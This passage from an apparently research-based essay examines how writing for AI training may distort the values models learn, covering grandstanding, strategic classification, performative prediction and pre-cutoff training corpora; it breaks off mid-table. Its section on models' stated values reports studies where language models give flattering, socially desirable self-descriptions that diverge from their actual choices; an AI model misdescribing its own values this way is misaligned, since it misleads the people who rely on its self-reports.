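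A sincere person could write any of these posts, so the words alone don't show who is grandstanding. Grubbs, Warmke and colleagues (2019), in *Moral grandstanding in public discourse*, compare grandstanding to lying, since two people can say the same false sentence when only one of them means to deceive. A grandstander may also believe everything she writes. The researchers therefore asked people about their motives in six studies, the largest with 2,519 Americans. People who reported seeking status through moral talk also tended to have status-seeking personalities and more moral and political conflict in their daily lives. But people who badly want to look virtuous have a reason to deny that motive on a questionnaire.

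Tosi and Warmke think grandstanding is usually bad because it makes people cynical about moral talk, wears out their capacity for outrage and pushes groups toward extreme positions. They concede that it sometimes does good, for example by drawing attention to a neglected injustice.

Westra, in *Virtue signaling and moral progress*, defends moralizing for show more strongly. Many harmful customs survive because people believe their peers expect them to follow along, even if few think the customs are right. British gentlemen went on dueling long after they knew the arguments against it. The night before he died in a duel, one of them wrote a will asking God to pardon him for taking part. Dueling ended when it came to look vulgar. In Westra's view, someone who condemns a practice to gain credit still tells everyone else what the community will no longer respect, and that can change what people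 do. Fanciullo and Hill reply in *What's Wrong With Virtue Signaling?* that such talk is useful only insofar as it signals a norm, which people can also do without seeking credit. If so, a sincere post about wallets could do the same good.

A self-serving post can accurately show what a community admires and still be weak evidence of how its author would act when money is at stake.

### How human audiences already shape moral talk

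People performed for one another online long before they thought of AI as an audience. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) measured how much likes and shares encourage outrage on Twitter. They trained a program on 26,000 labeled tweets to recognize moral outrage, then ran it on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court confirmation hearings, and the rest about a passenger forcibly removed from an overbooked United Airlines plane.

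When a user's outrage got twice the usual likes and shares, they expressed about 2 to 3 percent more outrage the next day. The effect was small, and it was weaker among people with a longer history on Twitter, who may have already done most of their learning. The researchers adjusted for how often people tweeted, how many followers they had and how much outrage they had expressed in the past week. The link could still have other causes, so they also ran two experiments with 120 participants each.

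Participants in the experiments scrolled through 12 tweets on a mock version of Twitter. For half of them, nine of the tweets expressed outrage, and for the other half none did. In each of 30 rounds, they then chose one of two tweets to post, trying to get as many likes as possible. Participants who had seen the outraged feed chose the outraged tweet in the first round by odds of about five to one, before they had received any likes. In the first experiment, outrage earned more likes on average, and both groups chose outraged tweets more often over time. In the second, people who had seen the neutral feed earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to post those instead.

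People can evidently learn restraint as well as outrage from likes, depending on what the audience rewards. But the researchers had asked participants to pursue likes, so the experiments show how quickly people can learn what pleases an audience, not how hard they normally try to please one. The team also measured only what people expressed, so we can't tell whether someone who posts angrier tweets after getting more likes is performing or has become angrier.

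In a later study, *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) messaged people who had just tweeted about American politics and asked what they had felt while writing. According to Dolan (2023), in *People systematically overperceive the level of moral outrage expressed in political tweets*, the team reached them within 15 minutes of posting. It collected answers from 333 writers and had 650 other people judge 30 of their tweets each. These readers thought the writers were more outraged than the writers said they were, but did not overestimate their happiness.

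One possible explanation is that people tweet more angrily than they feel, but Brady told Dolan that the early data suggest this can't account for the whole gap. Readers who spent more time following politics on social media overestimated outrage more, which suggests some of the error is the readers'. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that a processing error had duplicated some observations in the first three studies, but the results held after correction.

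In a further experiment, people who saw a feed of tweets whose outrage readers tend to overestimate came to think outrage was more normal in the network. Together with the first-round choices on the mock Twitter, this suggests a possible spiral in which readers overestimate how angry others are and then match the anger they think they see. The experiments tested those steps separately, not the whole spiral.

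People also care about appearances in surveys, where nobody can "like" their answers. They tend to underreport conduct that others disapprove of and overreport conduct that others admire, which researchers call social desirability bias. They admit to more disreputable behavior on a computer than on paper, presumably because a screen feels more private. The difference is larger when the behavior is very sensitive or people answer individually.

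Being identifiable doesn't always make people milder, however. *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (Rost, Stahel and Frey, 2016) analyzed 532,197 comments on 1,612 online petitions over three years and found that, during waves of public anger, people who gave their names were more aggressive than people who stayed anonymous. The paper argues that attackers see themselves as enforcing a social norm, and that giving their names lets them take credit for it. But commenters may have chosen whether to give their names, and the angriest may have given theirs because they were proud of what they wrote. People usually admire modest or law-abiding answers on a questionnaire about private conduct, but they may admire indignation in comments on a petition.

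### What does an AI audience add?

The best evidence on how people present themselves to AI comes from job and college applications. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found that people described themselves as more analytical when they thought an AI would assess them, because they believed AI values analytical people.

*Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical* (Petrova, 2026) describes 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants. In a pilot, the researchers advertised for an event planner on Upwork, a freelancing site. They told half the applicants that a person would review their applications and the other half that a machine would. Those who expected the machine rated themselves as much more analytical and less intuitive. In another study, people ranked eight of their own traits to gain entry to a paid research pool. They put the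 logical traits at the top when an AI was assessing them and mixed them more evenly with the intuitive ones when a person was.

These differences could have arisen because people hid their analytical side from human assessors. To check, the researchers asked people to describe themselves when nothing was at stake, then had them go through a mock application days later. People who faced the AI described themselves very differently than they had before. In a simulation with a strict cutoff for analytical thinking, more than a quarter of the people who passed under AI assessment would have failed under a human assessor.

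None of this shows that people moralize for AI. If they picture it as cold and logical, they might express less outrage, since outrage is emotional. Petrova reports early signs that applicants also changed how they described their ethical and social concerns, but doesn't say in which direction. The effect also depended on what people believed about the AI. When the researchers asked participants to imagine an AI that was good at understanding feelings, they stopped exaggerating their logical side, and some presented themselves as more intuitive than people facing a human assessor did. People used to a warm, talkative chatbot may therefore present themselves differently from people who imagine a cold, logical one.

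Being assessed also differs from having your writing used as training data. An assessor makes a decision about one applicant, usually soon, with a job or a college place at stake. When a forum post becomes training data, no decision about the writer follows, and the post is one among billions, so the writer has much less reason to try to impress anyone.

Unlike assessment, training gives people a reason to set an example. An applicant who puts "logical" first isn't trying to make the hiring software more logical. But some people who turned down stingy offers while training an AI may have been trying to teach it fairness. If the woman on the forum exaggerates her honesty so that future models will be honest, she isn't grandstanding, because she doesn't want credit.

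People who post online can get likes and shares within minutes, but they get no feedback from a model being trained on their text. If people learn to express outrage online through feedback, AI training can't teach them in the same way. People who post in public also already have human readers to impress, so adding an AI reader may make little difference.

Private chats with an AI may differ from public forums because they normally have no human audience. People may be as frank with a chatbot as they are in a computer survey, or franker. Someone asking how to hide a debt from her husband could become more careful, or make more excuses, after learning that the conversation will train a model. If knowing about AI training makes people present themselves as more virtuous, the change should be easier to find in chats than on forums. This prediction depends on how people picture the model and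 the company behind it.

A few people expect future AI to judge them personally, which would give them a reason to present themselves well in what they write. Tyler Cowen's advice to be nice to AI systems so that they will favor you assumes something similar. In The American Scholar, Dan Kagan-Kans imagines writers opening their articles by begging a "most wise GPT" to take their words to heart. Gwern hopes that a later AI will reconstruct people from their writing, and his suggestion is to "write for the persona you'd like to become".

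Someone who privately considers machines mere tools could follow this advice by arguing that they deserve kindness. She would be grandstanding for an AI, in nearly the sense Tosi and Warmke define. Their definition depends on what she wants, so it doesn't matter whether a model can admire her. A person who is polite to chatbots because she thinks they may have feelings is not grandstanding. Nobody seems to have counted how many people take the advice, or shown that it works.

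Kagan-Kans also suggests how an AI audience could reduce moralizing. He complains that writers have become "moral clerics writing for other moral clerics", preoccupied with winning favor in a small circle. A reader outside that circle, such as an AI, might give them a reason to write about something else.

### How to measure the effect online

No published study appears to have measured moral language online before and after people learned of AI training. The studies of Unsplash and DeviantArt measured how much people posted, and the laboratory experiments recorded choices about money.

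Comparing posts from 2021 and 2026 wouldn't settle the question, because other things also changed in those years. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, many people have drafted posts with chatbots, which may add moral sentiments the person never had. Platforms have changed which posts they promote, and people have had new events to be angry about.

A randomized experiment could separate these causes. Researchers could recruit regular members of a discussion site and record their posts for a month. They would then show each person one of three messages beside the text box. The first would say only that researchers are recording the posts. The second would add that an AI will learn from them, and the third that no AI will. The first message would control for feeling watched, and the third would show whether merely mentioning AI changes what people write. The researchers would have to train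 a model on the second group's posts for that group's message to be true.

The researchers could hide like counts from half of the people in each group to separate the effect of the training message from that of social media incentives. If the message increased moral talk by the same amount with and without visible likes, people would probably not be doing it for the likes. To limit AI-written text, the researchers could have everyone type into a window that records keystrokes and blocks pasting. Someone could still copy a chatbot's answer by hand, but steady typing with no pauses or corrections might reveal this.

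Brady and colleagues' outrage detector is free for academic use, but it was trained on Twitter controversies from 2017 to 2019 and would need testing on newer text. It would also miss calm moral boasts, such as a post about returning a wallet. To catch those, human readers who don't know which message each writer saw could rate the posts for claims of personal virtue.

The researchers would also need to know whether people had become more honest or only talked more about honesty. They could overpay every participant by a few dollars and see who reports the mistake. If people who saw the training message wrote more about honesty but were no more likely to report the overpayment, the extra talk was probably for show, or meant as a lesson for the AI. The researchers could then ask some of them, as Tosi and Warmke's test suggests, whether they would mind if the model learned from their posts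 without recording who wrote them.

Such an experiment might have to be large. Suppose 20 percent of posts normally contain a moral claim. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 22 percent, the researchers would need about 6,500 posts in each of two groups. If the rise was only to 20.5 percent, roughly as small in relative terms as the effect of doubled likes on Twitter, they would need about 100,000 in each group. Both figures assume that every post comes from a different person. The researchers would need more posts if they counted several from each person.

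Researchers could use Meta's 2025 announcement in Europe to study behavior outside an experiment, because it covered adults' public posts but not their friends-only posts. They could ask users to donate both kinds and compare them by difference-in-differences, as in the Unsplash study. If moral claims rose from 10 to 14 percent of public posts after the announcement but only from 10 to 12 percent of friends-only posts, the announcement might explain the extra 2 percentage points. The estimate would be wrong if people used chatbots more for public posts, or if Meta changed which public posts it promoted at the same time. Some people might also have started sharing their franker opinions only with friends, which would make public posts look more virtuous even though nobody had written anything differently. Researchers would therefore have to follow the same people in both places.

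## What does a model learn about human values from text written strategically?

A developer who hopes a model will learn human values from web text assumes that what people write is evidence of what they value. It can still be evidence when some people lie. If six in ten people would return a lost wallet but seven in ten consistently say they would, a developer who knows the gap can correct for it. The developer can't do this when the link between what people value and what they write changes by an unknown amount, either because some people's writing is no longer in the data or because those who remain write differently.

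A model learns to predict the next words in a particular setting, so it can learn separately that people boast on a professional networking site and confess on an anonymous forum. Strategic writing on one site needn't spoil what the model learns from the other. But when a question about lost wallets mentions neither setting, a chatbot's answer draws on some mixture of the two, and each site's share of the training text is only a rough guide to its influence on that answer.

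### Two errors that cancel

Suppose a community disagrees about whether AI companies should ask permission before training on people's work. View A is that they should, and view B is that they needn't. Let p be the share of people who hold A. Let a and b be the shares of A holders and B holders who leave the data. Among those who stay, let m be the share of A holders who write as if they held B, and n the share of B holders who write as if they held A. Then

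A's observed share = [p(1 − a)(1 − m) + (1 − p)(1 − b)n] ÷ [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

The numerator counts the A holders who stay and write what they think, plus the B holders who stay and pretend. The denominator counts everyone who stays. The terms a and b account for selection, and m and n account for misreporting. If nobody pretends and both groups leave at the same rate, the observed share equals p, even if most people leave.

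People who object to training are more likely to withdraw their writing, and people who think artists needn't be asked may find it awkward to say so.

| What happens | Write in favor of A | Write in favor of B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays and writes what they think | 500 | 500 | 50.0% |
| 40% of A holders and 5% of B holders leave | 300 | 475 | 38.7% |
| 20% of the remaining B holders then write as if they held A | 395 | 380 | 51.0% |

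The last figure is within a point of the truth, so a developer who checked it against an opinion poll would find nothing wrong. But 200 people who hold A are missing, along with any arguments only they would have made, and 95 of the 395 people writing in favor of A, nearly a quarter, don't believe it.

Different combinations of leaving and pretending can produce the same share. If nobody had left and 10 of the 500 B holders had pretended to hold A, A's share would also be 51.0 percent. It would be the same if nobody had pretended and 20 B holders had left, since 500 of 980 is 51.0 percent. The formula has five unknowns and the text supplies only one number, so the share alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened, or whether anything did.

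The errors cancel only on this question, because the departures distort results on every subject where the two groups differ, while the pretense affects only this one. Suppose the same people discuss whether their town should subsidize artists' studios, and nobody has a reason to pretend. If 80 percent of A holders and 40 percent of B holders are in favor, the true figure is 60 percent. Among the 775 who stayed, 430 are in favor, or 55.5 percent.

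The formula counts each writer once, but someone who posts every day has more influence on a model than someone who posts once a year. Developers' filters change the proportions again. A model can therefore misrepresent how common each value is in a community, even if every member writes honestly.

### When people know the rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard mathematical account of people who change their data to get a better result from an algorithm. It starts from the finding that the number of books in a family's home predicts how well a child does at school. A school could use that number to choose its students until parents realized they could buy books and leave them unread.

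In the model, a player called Jury publishes a rule, f, which gives each applicant +1 for acceptance or −1 for rejection. The other player, Contestant, sees the rule and can change an applicant's features from x to y at a cost of c(x, y). Contestant's best response is

Δ(x) = the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y)

Contestant gains 2 points by moving from rejection to acceptance, so it makes a change only if the change deducts fewer than 2 points. Jury wants to judge applicants by their original features. The "strategic maximum" is the highest accuracy Jury can achieve when Contestant responds this way.

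Suppose the school wants families that own more than 100 books, admission is worth 2 points to a family, and each book costs 0.02 points. If the school requires 101 books, a family with 10 can get in by buying 91 more for 1.82 points. If it requires 200, a family with 101 will buy the 99 it lacks for 1.98 points, but a family with 100 won't bother, because the books would cost as much as admission is worth. The school then admits exactly the families it wanted, but many of them had to buy useless books first.

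Hardt and colleagues showed that Jury can efficiently get close to the strategic maximum for a broad class of cost functions, though the problem is computationally intractable for cost functions in general. They also tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming.

A developer who tried to correct for strategic moral statements in the same way, by giving less weight to those that are easy to make, would lack information that Jury has. Jury knows what Contestant wants and how hard each change is to make, whereas people who write online may want customers, admiration, a fairer AI or simply to annoy a company. Jury also learns from examples marked with the right answer, such as how students actually did at school, and no such record exists of what a million forum members really value. The model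 also leaves out people who choose not to take part, because Contestant always applies.

Someone posting on a forum also gets no decision, unlike an applicant, and can't see the rule used to select text. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies applicants who respond to their own estimate of a hidden rule, and finds that a decision-maker can go wrong by assuming the applicants know the real rule. This is closer to the situation of people who write for AI, most of whom are guessing at how developers select and use text.

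Some changes in what people write reflect real changes in the people themselves. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) uses a mathematical model of lending that distinguishes applicants who fake a better financial position from those who pay more to improve it. Applicants and lenders adapt over many rounds, and, surprisingly, lenders that retrain their algorithms faster can end up with unqualified applicants who mostly fake. The distinction also matters for values. A woman who exaggerates her honesty on a forum may later feel obliged to live up to it, so her claim may be true by the time a model learns from it.

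### When the model changes the text

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) takes a more general approach that doesn't require knowing what people want. It covers predictions that affect what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that people produce once that model is in use. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's error on a piece of data Z, its performative risk is

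PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over data drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower error on the data that results from deploying it. Retraining a stable model on that data gives the same model.

The two can differ, and neither has to match what people would have written without the model. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, but the example can also be told about a forum. Suppose 70 percent of members would write that they'd return a lost wallet if the model predicted an even split. For every 10 points the model predicts above 50 percent, another 2 percent of members write the same thing, perhaps because a chatbot has told them it is normal. A model trained on the original text predicts 70 percent, which raises the true figure to 74. The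 next model predicts 74, and the figure rises to 74.8. After a few more rounds, the prediction and the true figure both settle at 75. The model is now right about what people write, and retraining changes nothing, but 5 of the 75 points come from the effect of its predictions.

The optimal model in this example predicts 83.3 percent, although only 76.7 percent of members then write that they'd return the wallet. It still has a lower squared error than the stable model, because its exaggeration makes members more alike and therefore easier to predict. A developer who cared only about prediction error would therefore have a reason to prefer a model that makes people's stated values more uniform.

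Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, it curves upward everywhere like a bowl) and the data respond gradually enough to changes in the model. The data respond gradually enough if they are ε-sensitive for a small ε, meaning that the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is never more than ε times the distance between θ and θ′. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the guarantee to many more problems, including some with several competing models or data that depend on the past.

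Strategic classification is a special case of this framework. D(θ) can change for any reason, so the framework covers selection, such as people who stop posting, as well as misreporting. It fits the web less well in other respects. The 2020 version assumes that the data depend only on the model in use, so that the same model always leads to the same data, but what people post also depends on lawsuits, news and other companies' products. The photographers on Unsplash seem to have reacted to the release of a dataset, not to a model. The original proof also requires a bowl-shaped error function, which large language models don't have.

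Performative prediction has a more basic limitation for learning values, which is that it doesn't represent why people change what they say. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that it makes assumptions about how smoothly data respond to a model, while other approaches in the field describe what people are trying to achieve. D(θ) can show that 5 percent more people now praise honesty, but not whether a chatbot convinced them or they only wanted to look good.

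### Teaching can make values clearer

Strategic text can also be better evidence than ordinary text. Someone who knows that a model will learn from her writing may choose examples that make her values easier to infer. To teach a child about even numbers, you'd show 2, 18 and 202, because a child who saw only 2, 2 and 2 might conclude that "even" means "two". Similarly, a person teaching a model about honesty could describe returning a wallet when she was short of money and nobody had seen her pick it up. Those details rule out the explanations that she didn't need the money or was afraid of being caught.

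In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) tested whether people teach like this without instruction. In one experiment, 58 people moved around a grid of colored tiles toward a goal, knowing which colors were safe and which lost them points. Half just did the task. The others also scored points for themselves, but they knew that another person would watch their route and then try a different grid, and that the watcher's points would be added to their bonus.

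People who were just doing the task took efficient routes, while those demonstrating it wandered across several safe colors and sometimes went back and forth between them. Demonstrators made an average of 1.38 returns to tiles they had already visited, compared with 0.10 for the others. These routes look odd, but they make clear which colors are safe. A standard algorithm that infers goals from actions estimated the tiles' true values more accurately when it learned from the demonstrators' routes. This is encouraging for web text because neither the algorithm nor pretraining was designed to learn from teachers.

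A developer can't tell who is teaching, though. Milli and Dragan (2019) asked in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* whether it is worse to treat a teacher's behavior as ordinary or to treat ordinary behavior as teaching. In their example, a robot watches a person walk to a destination and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, an ordinary walker is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it's allowed.

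Suppose the robot is undecided about whether the grass is off limits, and it sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes she is behaving ordinarily, it puts the chance that the grass is off limits at two in three. If it assumes she is teaching, it becomes certain, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if that were allowed. That certainty is unfounded if she was only walking. A developer who assumed that every blogger was teaching would similarly read meaning into everything the bloggers left out.

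Milli and Dragan proved that the four combinations always rank in the same order, apart from ties, when the person and the learner want the same outcome.

| | Learner assumes ordinary behavior | Learner assumes teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Person is teaching | Second best | Best |
| Person behaves ordinarily | Third | Worst |

The proof ranks the pairings of person and learner. A teacher does best with a learner that assumes she is teaching, so that pair ranks first. A teacher with a learner that assumes ordinary behavior ranks second, because she chooses her actions to help that learner and so does at least as well with it as an ordinary person would. An ordinary person with that same learner ranks third, and an ordinary person with a learner that assumes teaching ranks last, because an ordinary person does best with a learner that assumes ordinary behavior.

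On the routes from the colored-tile experiment, assuming ordinary behavior worked at least as well as assuming teaching, even for the people who were trying to teach. One reason may be that many of them weren't teaching consistently. The mathematical model of a teacher was the better description of only 70 percent of them. In simulations with that mixture, accuracy fell to 90 percent for the learner that assumed teaching and hardly changed for the learner that assumed ordinary behavior. That inconsistency explains only part of the result, so people must also depart from the model in ways the researchers didn't identify.

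If the writers mean to help, taking a text at face value therefore seems the safer choice for a developer who doesn't know who wrote it or why, but many writers don't mean to help. The 95 people in the earlier example who wrote in favor of a view they didn't hold weren't helping anyone learn what they thought, and neither is a paint maker who plants praise for its own paint. The proof doesn't apply to such writers, who want readers to take them at face value.

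Even well-meaning teachers need some cooperation from the learner. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that a demonstration communicates something extra only if both sides understand that the actor intends it to. A parent who washes her hands slowly and looks at her child has that shared understanding, but a writer lacks it when she addresses a model that may or may not exist in two years, through filters she can't see.

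The grid experiments also had a right answer, because the researchers had decided which tiles were safe and told the participants. The ultimatum game has no such answer, so nobody can check whether people who rejected more offers while training an AI were showing their usual sense of fairness more clearly or teaching a stricter standard than they follow themselves.

### Should a model learn ideals or conduct?

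Whether that stricter standard is a distortion depends on what the model is supposed to learn. Of the ten forum members, six would return a lost wallet and nine say they would, so three misdescribe their own conduct. But if all nine sincerely believe that people ought to return wallets, the thread is an accurate record of that belief. In the formula, m and n are undefined until someone decides whether "holding view A" means acting on it or believing in it.

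Treiman and colleagues treat ordinary behavior as the baseline and warn that what people do while training an AI "does not necessarily align with baseline preferences," which they call a challenge for AI development. But ordinary behavior is not necessarily a better guide to what people want from an AI than their behavior during training. In an ordinary round of the game, people may accept a stingy offer for the immediate money and think less of themselves for it.

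The main argument for learning people's ideals rather than their conduct is that people regret a lot of what they do, and few would want an assistant that shared their weaknesses. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked people and models for advice about everyday dilemmas. In one, a flash sale on a dream trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the person asking hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All of the people advised waiting, while xAI's Grok 4 recommended booking. Yet plenty of people presumably do buy in flash sales, since companies keep running them. A model would therefore recommend buying if it learned from people's purchases, and waiting if it learned from their advice.

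The argument for learning values from conduct is that people can easily state ideals without living by them. Thousands of posts praising honesty and kindness can teach a model that both are good, but not what to do when they conflict, as they might when a friend asks whether his novel is any good. People's choices show how much of one thing they will give up for another. They also expose ideals that nobody follows and that people may praise only because everyone else does.

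However, what people do isn't always more sincere than what they write. The British duelist who asked God's pardon in his will meant what he wrote, but he fought to keep up appearances. A model that learned from his conduct would have concluded that he approved of dueling.

The better target probably depends on the model's job. A self-driving car needs to know how people really drive. A chatbot that gives advice, or acts for someone, should lean toward what people think is right, and most of all toward ideals they keep to even when they lose something by it. Web text contains little evidence of that kind. Even the ultimatum game provides only a little, because participants gave up almost nothing by rejecting an unfair offer.

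### Models' stated values and their choices

If people overstate their virtues in writing, a model trained on that writing might also give flattering descriptions of itself that don't match its choices. Researchers have found something similar, at least in questionnaires.

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-question test of the Big Five personality traits, which include extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. When GPT-4 saw 20 questions at a time instead of one, its answers moved toward the socially desirable end of each trait by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. Given five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality test more than 90 percent of the time. Telling GPT-4 it was taking a personality test had about the same effect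 as showing it five questions at once. Rewording the questions so that agreement meant the opposite cut the shift by about half, so part of the shift may be a tendency to agree with any statement.

Newer models can also shift their answers to look good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models play 50 invented characters, first answering honestly and then trying to make the best possible impression. The answers shifted a great deal on ordinary rating scales, but much less when models had to choose between two statements that sounded equally good. Because the models were told to make a good impression, the study measures how far they can shift their answers more than how far they do so unprompted. A 2025 review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics*, reports that models also do this without being told to, avoiding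 admitting to less respectable values such as hedonism when asked directly but revealing them when asked indirectly.

Such self-descriptions are a poor guide to what models do. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' personality scores with their behavior in tasks adapted from psychology, such as a card game that measures risk-taking. Only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the direction that psychologists find in people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Instructing a model to be agreeable made it rate itself as much more agreeable but hardly changed how often it gave in to a user's opinion. The gap between self-description and behavior may be smaller in current systems, because the largest Qwen model tested had 82 percent of its links in the expected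 direction and the study included no reasoning models.

Taubenfeld and colleagues found a similar mismatch in 25 models. All of them rated themselves as unlikely to recommend impulsive actions, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time in dilemmas where people disagreed.

The gap between the values a model states and the values its choices reflect depends heavily on how researchers ask. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models rank 16 values and then choose in dilemmas where those values conflicted. When models had to pick a side every time, the largest Llama 3.1 model's stated ranking and the ranking implied by its choices had a correlation of about 0.2 (1 is a perfect match). Letting it answer "depends" or "equal" when comparing values in the abstract raised the correlation to about 0.7, because only its firmer preferences counted.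 Allowing those answers in the dilemmas too pushed the correlation for many models to around zero or below, because they seldom picked a side.

Many of these choices are also hypothetical. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) objects that earlier studies of "revealed" preferences let models choose without facing any consequences. In its experiments, 20 models had to carry out the tasks they picked. That is a better test of conduct, but it measures which tasks models prefer, and those preferences may have little to do with honesty or fairness.

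Nobody can yet trace this gap to people who write with AI training in mind. People gave flattering answers to personality tests for decades before language models existed, and a model could have learned the habit from those answers. GPT-4 showed the largest shift in Salecha and colleagues' study, and nearly all of GPT-4's pretraining text dates from before ChatGPT's release, when few people would have thought about AI training as they wrote.

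Post-training is another likely cause. Han and colleagues compared six models before and after post-training and found that it made them describe themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that the worked examples used early in post-training largely set the values a model expresses, and that the usual later training on better and worse answers changes them little. Developers choose those examples to make a model helpful and polite, so the examples could produce a flattering self-description regardless of what people had written online.

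Post-training may also explain why models consistently favor one option in dilemmas that divide people. In the dilemmas where Taubenfeld and colleagues' human raters split about evenly, a single model gave the same recommendation more than 91 percent of the time on average, partly because the researchers told it to commit to one. Models from ten families agreed at least 83 percent of the time. If web text influences which option models favor, a modest distortion in that text could matter a great deal. In the example of the 1,000 writers, the departures alone would turn an even split into a clear majority for B, and a model that always followed the majority would then never recommend A.

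To find out how much a model's values depend on writers knowing that their posts will be used for training, researchers would need two sets of posts that differ only in whether the writers knew. They would add each set to the same pretraining data, give both models identical post-training, and compare the models' stated values with their choices. Studies that start from finished base models can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), for instance, compares five sequences of post-training but doesn't score the models' values beforehand.

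## Can the distortion be detected and corrected?

Text that people wrote before AI training began is the closest substitute for text from people who don't know about it. A web crawl from 2019 contains work that artists deleted in 2023, and almost nobody in it was writing for a chatbot, so using older text deals with both selection and misreporting. The developer needs to know when each page was written, but not how large either effect is.

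### Older text

Researchers have recently trained several models on text from before a cutoff date, mostly to study history or forecasting. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913.

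Neither team kept out all later text. Talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a volume that was probably cataloged under the year its series began instead of the year it came out. Such slips were rare, since even on a lenient count TypewriterLM could describe fewer than 1 percent of the later events in their test. But as Luo and colleagues point out, a modern attitude is much harder to spot than a mention of a 1964 law in a model with a 1913 cutoff. A developer who chose a cutoff of 2021 would have a similar problem with pages that their owners had since rewritten. Using an archived crawl would avoid most of this problem because it records when each page was copied.

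Post-training can also reintroduce present-day influence. Levine and colleagues taught talkie to converse using etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides, but then used a current Claude model to judge its answers. An earlier version spoke in listicles after this training. Luo and colleagues were stricter, limiting each answer in their post-training data to words from a historical source passage and common function words such as "the", but they still had Claude write the first thousand questions. A developer who kept strategic writing out of pretraining could let some of its influence back in by using today's chatbots to write or grade the post-training examples.

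Models trained on old text are also weaker. Talkie does worse on standard tests than a model of the same design trained on modern web pages, although removing questions that make no sense in 1930 roughly halves the gap. The gap is partly due to poor scanning. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books got only 30 percent of the benefit of human transcriptions. These problems would mostly disappear with a cutoff of 2021, because the text is plentiful and already digital.

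The people missing from old books are a bigger problem. Nearly 98 percent of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library, and very little of it comes from outside the United States and Britain. Models now exist for other languages, including pre-1918 Polish (*Wieszcz-XIX*, 2026) and classical Chinese (*Lüshi-1840*, 2026), but they still leave out everyone who never got into print. Using old books avoids selection by people who dislike AI but introduces much stronger selection by wealth, sex and schooling.

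Both English teams warn that their models can produce offensive text because the models reflect the values of their sources. Those values come from more than one period. According to *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, talkie sometimes gives the current president as Herbert Hoover and sometimes as James Buchanan, who left office in 1861. A model with a 2021 cutoff would be much less dated, but it would fail on questions that AI has raised. For example, few people had written by then about whether companies should ask artists before training on their work.

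The existing models closest to what this remedy needs come in families with a new training cutoff each year. *Wieszcz-XIX* mentions one that runs from 1999 to 2024. Its makers built it for forecasting and used yearly cutoffs so that a model couldn't "predict" events it had already read about. Comparing the values of the 2021 and 2024 models would be an inexpensive first test for distortion, although much else changed in those years. Asking a current model to answer as if it were 2021 is probably not a good substitute. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 reproduced the style of the period much better than a current model did.

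A date cutoff removes only what people changed because of AI. Older text still contains moralizing for human readers and pages that companies wrote to rank well in search engines.

### Reweighting

A developer who wants recent text can try to undo the distortion arithmetically. In the example of the 1,000 writers, who were evenly split over whether AI companies should ask permission (view A) or needn't (view B), 395 people ended up writing in favor of A and 380 in favor of B. Suppose the developer knows that 40 percent of A holders and 5 percent of B holders left, and that 20 percent of the remaining B holders wrote as if they held A. The calculation then runs backward:

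1. The 380 people who wrote in favor of B are the 80 percent of remaining B holders who were sincere, so 380 ÷ 0.80 = 475 B holders stayed.
2. The other 775 − 475 = 300 people who stayed must hold A.
3. Those 300 are 60 percent of the original A holders, so there were 300 ÷ 0.60 = 500.
4. The 475 are 95 percent of the original B holders, so there were 475 ÷ 0.95 = 500.

The estimate for A is 500 out of 1,000, or 50 percent, which is correct. Now suppose the developer uses the right rates of leaving but thinks that only 10 percent of B holders pretended. Step 1 gives 380 ÷ 0.90 = 422 B holders who stayed, which leaves 353 A holders. The correction for people who left raises these to 588 A holders and 444 B holders, so the estimate for A is 57 percent.

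| Correction | Estimated share holding A |
|---|---|
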